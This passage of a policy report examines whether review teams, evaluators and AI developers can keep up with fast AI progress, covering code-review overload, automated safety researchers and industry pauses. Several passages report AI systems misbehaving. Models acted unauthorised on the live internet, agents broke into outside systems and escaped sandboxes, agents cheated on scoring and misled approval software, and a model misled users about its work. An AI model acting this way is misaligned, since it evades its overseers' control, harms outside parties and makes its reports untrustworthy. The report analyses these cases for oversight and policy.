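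A fast result may be falsely reassuring. In July 2026 the institute warned that tests with a small computing budget can understate how good a model is at hacking, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). In October the British government announced another £120 million for the institute, nearly two years of its current budget (The Straits Times, *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*).

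Funding does not guarantee the institute access to models, because developers provide it voluntarily. The institute cannot approve or ban models, as Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* points out. Reports in September said the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review. The institute said that month that no organisation outside the US had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. By 12 October it was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

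Adding testers also adds places where a test can go wrong. In August the institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's exercises. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and researchers stopped it after about an hour.

Governments can also share simpler work. The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said a central monitoring service had helped cut the time to fix known weaknesses in government systems from 50 days to eight, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. The figure comes from a politician, and the average could have fallen partly because the service found more weaknesses that were easy to fix. Still, a small agency that can't afford its own security team has a lot to gain from such a service.

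### The limit on automation

AI software can read more cases than any reserve, but it speeds up only the part of the work it takes over. If people must do a share s of the handling time and software does the rest k times as fast, then

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/k).

Engineers call this Amdahl's law. However fast the software becomes, the speed-up can't exceed 1/s.

| Share of time that stays human | Software twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
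|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.4x | 2.2x | 2.5x |
| 20% | 1.7x | 3.6x | 5x |
| 10% | 1.8x | 5.3x | 10x |
| 5% | 1.9x | 6.9x | 20x |

A benefits appeal might take an official an hour, including 24 minutes to hear the applicant and decide. If software did the other 36 minutes of work instantly, the official could handle 2.5 times as many appeals. If the number of appeals doubled every four months, it would catch up with this new capacity in a little over five months.

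Software can also create work for people. If the official spent six minutes per appeal on the software's false alarms, human time would rise to 30 minutes and the limit would fall to 2x. A manager can raise the limit by reducing the human share, but in the appeals office this would mean shorter hearings.

Anthropic reached a limit of this kind in spring 2026. It used automated reviewers to check the environments in which its models practise tasks, because a model that can cheat in training may learn to cheat elsewhere. A person had to decide what to do about each flagged environment. The company was producing environments faster than it could vet them, and problems began to arise faster than it could fix them. People also dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

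### Code review at a company that doubled its output

The best evidence on what happens to human review comes from software companies, where programmers submit changes as pull requests, which colleagues normally read before the changes become part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to double their output with AI within a year.

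| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share that AI software reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |

Output per developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level. Because the company also had more active developers, the total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

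People reviewed more code than before, but the share of pull requests that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%. Because the total also grew substantially, about nine times as many pull requests went without human review. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading, but reviewers seem to have handled most of the extra work by doing less on each pull request.

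The company's usual quality figures did not get worse. Developers reversed a slightly smaller share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but these figures would not show whether code was slowly becoming harder to maintain. AI-written pull requests also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to acceptance, which suggests that reviewers did not approve them without scrutiny.

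This was one company that set no limit on spending for AI tools. Developers chose when to start using them, so He and colleagues can't say exactly how much of the growth AI caused. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied an individual developer's output by 1.46. Reviewers would face the same problem whatever the cause, because they have to handle the total output.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), a wider study, found a weaker pattern in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without signs of AI use, and the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically about eight percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few very active people probably account for much of it. The rate fell below 30% for "fleet operators", apparently people who run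 many agents. Their rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so AI cannot explain all of the difference.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 79% of surveyed developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their reviews, but only 13% used it to choose which pull requests deserved attention. An overloaded team might gain more from the second use, as long as it also checks a random sample of the pull requests the AI ranks low.

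### Automated safety researchers

AI can also help fix the problems that reviewers find. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. For each behaviour, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours reading earlier research, inventing and testing training methods, and sharing the results.

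A separate program scored each method, and there was one test the agents never saw. The leading method beat the untrained model on that hidden test for all ten behaviours. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and mostly held in conversations of several turns.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas on seven of the behaviours and gave each up to eight hours. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a researcher.

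The comparison favours the agents because the researchers had to submit an idea without testing and improving it. The agents' score was also the best of about 150 attempts, so luck inflated it. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the contest as a direct comparison. They suggest that people should choose the tests and refine the methods agents find.

The agents also depend on someone noticing a problem and building a way to measure it. A behaviour that first appeared last week would have no public test. Some failures may show up only after an agent has worked for days, so each attempt would take much longer than the half-hour training runs in this study. This kind of automation could quickly clear a list of known faults, but it would help less with the unexplained incidents at the top of a safety team's queue.

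Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, and eight tried to mislead the software that approved their plans. None of these attempts became a reported result. But the software that looked for cheating, like the agents, ran on Claude Opus 4.8, so it could have missed tricks that the agents did not recognise as cheating.

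Two of the precautions would suit any office that uses AI both to produce work and to check it. Each agent had to describe its method in writing before it saw the result, so it couldn't change its explanation afterwards. The operating system also blocked the agents from accessing the hidden test.

### When the checker makes the same mistake

Suppose a writer and a checker each miss 10% of possible errors. Only 1% get past both if their misses are independent, but 10% do if they miss the same errors, in which case the check catches nothing. Two copies of one AI model learned from the same data, so they probably miss many of the same errors, and adding a third copy would help little.

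In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues apply this concern to safety research. They argue that AI agents could produce research that convinces both people and other agents but contains critical errors, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. A developer would then be wrongly confident that its next model was safe. They expect this problem mainly in work where nobody can reliably tell a good answer from a bad one. Chen and colleagues avoided such work by choosing behaviours that existing tests could measure.

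Anthropic took a similar risk when it let Claude Opus 4.6 help repair its own tests and analyse the results. Anthropic judged the danger small, partly because it had found no evidence that the model had dangerous goals. This argument is partly circular if that finding relied on any tests the model had worked on. Anthropic also warned that teams in a hurry "may accept code changes they don't fully understand". It could reduce the risk by asking people outside the release team to check the repairs with help from another developer's model.

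A manager can measure both careless approval and shared blind spots by planting known errors in the queue. Airports do this by adding images of fake weapons to X-ray scans of luggage. If a reviewer finds 30 of 50 planted errors, real errors are probably getting through too. The manager can also run the same cases through the AI checker to see whether it misses the errors that people miss. But people can plant only the kinds of error they already know about, so the team still needs somebody to examine a few approved cases from scratch.

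Checking time records takes less work. If a proper review takes 30 minutes and one person approves 40 cases in an eight-hour day, that person cannot have reviewed most of them properly. The manager should find out how many cases each reviewer has to handle before blaming anyone, because the workload may have left no time for proper reviews.

### Options compared

| Option | Time before it helps | Main cost | Main failure |
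|---|---|---|---|
| Triage with a random check | Days | Reviewers' time on the sample (30% in the example) | Serious cases sit among the deferred ones |
| Trained reserve | Days, if training is complete | Training days, and delays to other work | Managers send people to the wrong problem |
| New permanent staff | Four to five months in the example | Salaries, and experienced reviewers' time | The load outgrows the larger team |
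| Public evaluator | Years to build, then days or weeks per model | £66 million a year for the UK's | Developers or governments withhold models |
| AI review | Weeks to months | Software, and people's time on its warnings | People stop reading, and the software repeats the writer's mistakes |

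## Slowing the flow of new capabilities

Reserves, recruits and review software let an institution handle more work. AI developers and governments can also make the work arrive more slowly, by delaying new models or by lengthening the time capability takes to double. A hospital or school can't slow the whole industry. It can put off its own use of a new model, but that doesn't stop criminals or students from using it.

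### Pauses and slower growth compared

If capability doubles every d months and all developers stop for P months, then once they resume,

capability after t months = 2^((t − P)/d).

The pause delays the growth curve by P months but doesn't change its slope. Slower growth lengthens the doubling time, d. The table compares a six-month pause with an increase in the doubling time from four months to eight.

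| Time from now | No slowdown | Six-month pause, starting now | Doubling time of eight months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.8x | 1x | 1.7x |
| 1 year | 8x | 2.8x | 2.8x |
| 2 years | 64x | 23x | 8x |
| 3 years | 512x | 181x | 23x |

Either measure alone cuts the first year's growth from 8x to about 2.8x. After that year, capability grows at its old rate if it was only paused, but with a longer doubling time it keeps falling further behind the original trend.

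Suppose a team can handle 100 cases a month and receives 80, and its caseload grows with AI capability, doubling every four months. Without a slowdown, the team reaches its limit after 1.3 months. A six-month pause in capability growth postpones this to 7.3 months, but if nobody uses the pause to prepare, the team then falls behind just as quickly as it would have without it. If the manager doubles the team's capacity during the pause, the team reaches its limit after 11.3 months. If growth instead slows to a doubling every eight months, the team reaches its limit after only 2.6 months, but doubling its capacity gains eight months instead of four.

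A pause may achieve less than the formula suggests. Researchers keep having ideas and suppliers keep delivering chips during the pause, so developers may progress faster than usual after they restart. If they make up half of the lost progress, a six-month pause delays new capabilities by three months.

### The head start with Mythos Preview

A developer can also finish a model and let only some people use it. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave only to its partners in Project Glasswing. Anthropic explained that no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. If a competitor released a similar model without such safeguards, almost anyone could attack flawed software cheaply.

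Within a month, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, though Anthropic's total does not show how many they repaired. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious, and a bank used the model to help stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. Mozilla, which has its own programmers, was able to use the time to repair flaws in Firefox.

Volunteer projects gained much less from the head start. By 22 May their maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them, and 18 days later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. The head start had lasted about nine weeks, less than the 90 days that software makers conventionally get to fix a single flaw.

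Fable 5 had safeguards against hacking requests, so attackers did not immediately get everything the partners had. But OpenAI also had a capable model, GPT-5.5, which it released the same month Anthropic's project began. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute could not properly verify the final version of GPT-5.5's safeguards. If Schneier is right that other models were as good as Mythos at finding flaws, the defenders' advantage actually lasted less than nine weeks.

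The head start therefore helped organisations that had both the model and people to make repairs. Anthropic has since supported an open-source foundation's work to help maintainers handle reports, which addresses the shortage of people more directly than extra weeks of secrecy. A developer could also tie the wider release to repairs, for instance by waiting until maintainers had patched 80% of the serious flaws they knew about. The release date would then depend on the slowest projects, and a competitor might release its own model first.

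OpenAI restricted only the most advanced hacking functions of GPT-6 Astra, and planned to let more defenders use them later. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in tests where people tried to trick it, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of getting past the model's refusals at least once. Separate filters and account checks should lower that figure, but a partial restriction depends on all of these safeguards working.

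### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped

Most of the pauses in 2026 followed OpenAI's discovery that its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July.

| What the company stopped | For how long | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use internet-connected tools | Different for each type of run | Some resumed under new controls, but many Astra runs were still paused on 18 August |
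| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks | It resumed smaller-scale work first |
| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | The run restarted, while some small experiments stayed on hold |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days, until 1 October | Both resumed after repairs |
| OpenAI: public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled | OpenAI hoped to reuse the base model |
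| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Smaller-scale research continued |
| Anthropic: general release of new frontier models | From November | The pause was still in force at the end of the month |

Anthropic disclosed in its August post on its security efforts that it had halted external cyber tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

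None of these pauses stopped a whole company. OpenAI says its August pause "did not halt all research". It used the time to isolate its computers better and extend its monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power that the monitored work uses. With a fixed number of computers, that would mean about a sixth less monitored work. This extra computing is still needed after the pause, so better safeguards may slow development a little even when nobody is deliberately holding it back.

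Under the new rules, staff had to pause an activity if they could not confirm within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. OpenAI began its second pause a month later, after the incident in which its automatic stop failed.

This time OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. They escaped sandboxes, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate with one another, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. OpenAI says it found no easy route to the internet that its monitors would have missed. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Its developers had fixed the cause in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds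 that METR and the research group Redwood, which had found other weaknesses in an earlier review, had not verified OpenAI's fixes for those weaknesses.

If capability doubles every four months, an 11-day pause leaves it about 6% lower at any later date than it would be without the pause. The September pause therefore gave outside institutions hardly any time. Its main benefit was that OpenAI repaired its own systems.

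OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due in October, for a different reason. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* reports that the model sometimes misled users about what it had done and continued tasks without checking with them, even when using outside tools was risky. But OpenAI kept releasing new versions of Sol that autumn, so customers who had to test every new model got little relief.

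Anthropic's delay is longer and came before any known incident with the model it delayed. The company postponed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic used the time to fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that it had moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 other employees.

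If the whole industry waited six weeks, capability would be about 21% lower at any later date than without the delay. Amodei concedes that Anthropic's smaller-scale research will make up some, but by no means all, of the lost time. At the beginning of December, OpenAI had been training again for two months, while Anthropic still planned to start in January unless its safety work fell short.

### Proposals to pace the whole industry

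A company that pauses alone risks losing customers to its competitors. *Coordinated pausing*, an earlier proposal by Alaga and Schuett, would have had a developer pause some of its work whenever one of its models failed a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers would then pause related work until suitable precautions were in place.

In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to pace automated AI development. It does not ask anyone to slow down yet. One version has 1,171 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. The signatories argue that society may need the option to buy time, but that every company and country is under pressure not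 to slow down alone.

Amodei went further in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which has three steps:

1. Companies give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees.
2. Democratic governments and the industry jointly govern the pace of AI.
3. The United States seeks an agreement with China on AI safety while keeping its controls on chip exports.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone and has since begun working with such evaluators. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on the day the essay appeared. However, an endorsement is easy to give, and none of the companies' chief executives can carry out the second or third step.

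By 30 November, Amodei was proposing a US federal law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for risk assessments, outside testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and rules for the overall pace of frontier AI development. Companies would have to assess risks before training a model and before using it internally, which would close the gap in laws that apply only once a model is released. A regulator could ban the release of a model that was too dangerous.

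The speed limit, the most specific part, would make a developer wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14, which it may lengthen. The Straits Times sees the difference as a sign of pressure from investors, to whom Anthropic had sold shares earlier that month.

The results below assume that a developer needs 90 days to build each generation of models, about Anthropic's recent pace, and that capability doubles every four months. They also assume that all work on the next generation stops during the wait.

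| Wait | Time per generation | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 days | 4 months | 8x |
| 14 days | 104 days | 4.6 months | 6x |
| 60 days | 150 days | 6.7 months | 3.5x |
| 90 days | 180 days | 8 months | 2.8x |

The real effect would be smaller, because people and older models would keep working during the wait. But the rule has more effect as AI speeds up research. If a generation took ten days to build, a 14-day wait would more than double the cycle, and no further speed-up could make the cycle shorter than two weeks. At the current pace, Anthropic's version is mainly a safeguard against runaway acceleration.

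A government could also limit the computing power used in training. Suppose larger training runs multiply the effective computing power behind the best models by four each year, and better methods multiply it by three, which is roughly what Epoch AI once estimated. Freezing the size of the largest run would then cut yearly growth from 12x to 3x and lengthen the doubling time from 3.3 months to 7.6. The freeze would achieve less if AI systems doing research found better methods faster than people had.

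A few hours after Amodei's second essay appeared, OpenAI proposed evolving limits on how far AI can exceed human intelligence. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is easy to calculate but does not directly show whether a model can break into a network, so OpenAI would combine it with other tests.

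*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) supports much of the proposed law but objects to Anthropic's strategy of leading by example. Amodei believes that competitors copy responsible practices, especially those of the leading company, but admits that staying ahead also speeds up the field. If Anthropic's precautions are inadequate, as Mowshowitz thinks, its competitors will copy them along with its speed.

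### The case against slowing down

President Trump vowed in September never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press' *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). This matters for any proposed federal law, because Congress needs a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override a veto. His government has agreed to an AI incident channel with China and a voluntary accord with developers, but neither limits how fast AI is developed.

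The best argument for his refusal is that a country that slows down alone may lose its lead to one that doesn't. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China about six or seven months behind the United States. If American capability started doubling every eight months while China's kept doubling every four, China would catch up in about 13 months. The US government would then have less influence over any international rules, and its opponents might have better hacking tools than its defenders have.

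ChinaTalk argues that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies might slow down too, because they learn from American models and methods. Without that help, they would be 13 or 14 months behind. If American companies held each model back for another six months, Chinese companies would have about six months' less new material to learn from, so the gap might hardly change. Limits on American computing power or automated research would shrink the lead, but probably not eliminate it.

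The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also expects domestic US rules to slow China, and suggests introducing them before seeking an international agreement. Both arguments depend on how much Chinese companies still need American models. If they could soon progress just as fast without them, the 13-month calculation would be more accurate. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay that favours restraint, regards international feasibility as one of the hardest questions, but notes that governments have made extraordinary efforts before when political will was strong.

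Mark Zuckerberg implied in September that the industry as a whole does not need to slow down. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he pointed to Meta's own decision to delay a model. A company that finds a fault in a product can hold back that product without stopping competitors whose products may not have the fault. OpenAI did this with GPT-6.1 Astra. A speed limit for the whole industry would also penalise careful companies as much as careless ones, and could protect the leading companies from new competitors.

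His approach works if the company notices the fault and is willing to accept the delay. OpenAI took weeks to discover that its agent had entered an Australian government system, so it could not have held anything back in June. It says its September pause had a "real competitive cost" and that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. Companies would at least need to disclose enough to show that none is undercutting the others.

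Delay also harms people who would have benefited from better AI. If a new model led to a treatment that saved 1,000 lives a month, delaying it by six weeks would mean about 1,400 more deaths. Amodei, who entered AI hoping to speed up medical research, calls a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly for this reason.

The number of lives lost to a pause depends on what else delays the treatment. Ojha, in *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, points out that a miracle drug still has to get through trials, regulators, insurers and hospitals. If a hospital network would have needed another year to organise a trial anyway, a six-week delay to the model might not delay the treatment. Faster approval of beneficial uses could then save more time than the pause loses. Officials would still need to be careful, since a rushed drug approval can kill people.

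Mowshowitz observes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that people who disagree about pacing often disagree first about how fast AI will improve. Someone who expects useful software to improve gradually will see little reason to accept these downsides, while someone who expects AI to start building its own successors within a year or two may think six weeks is far too short.

### Whether institutions should match AI's speed

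Amodei has compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. Hearings and consultation are slow, but they catch mistakes and make people more willing to accept decisions that go against them. Institutions could lose these benefits if they sped up, as the comparison suggests they should.

Universities that hurried to adopt AI-text detectors in 2023 risked accusing innocent students. A committee that first asked about error rates and how the tool treated foreign students might have avoided this mistake. A university that changed its rules with every new model would make more such mistakes, and its students would not know which rules applied to them.

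Officials can roughly estimate whether a consultation is worth the delay. Suppose it takes three months, and a bad rule would stay in force for two years and do as much harm each month as having no rule. Waiting then allows three months of harm. The expected harm from acting at once is 24 months of harm multiplied by the chance of a bad rule that consultation would have prevented. Consultation is worthwhile if that chance is above 3/24, or 12.5%. Officials should be readier to act first if the harm from having no rule is growing quickly or if they can reverse a bad rule within weeks.

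Waiting also has consequences, often for people who had no say in the decision, such as the EU job applicants whose protections legislators postponed. Meanwhile, companies sign contracts and build products around the existing rules, which makes later changes more expensive. If an institution takes a year to hear everybody, the most important choices may no longer be open.

FedRAMP could move quickly because it had prepared early, but an institution that starts late can still use a temporary measure. A university could have students write one essay per course under supervision this term while its committee consults on a permanent policy, because it can return to take-home essays next year. It should not shorten the hearing for a student accused of cheating, because an apology will not fully undo a wrongful expulsion.
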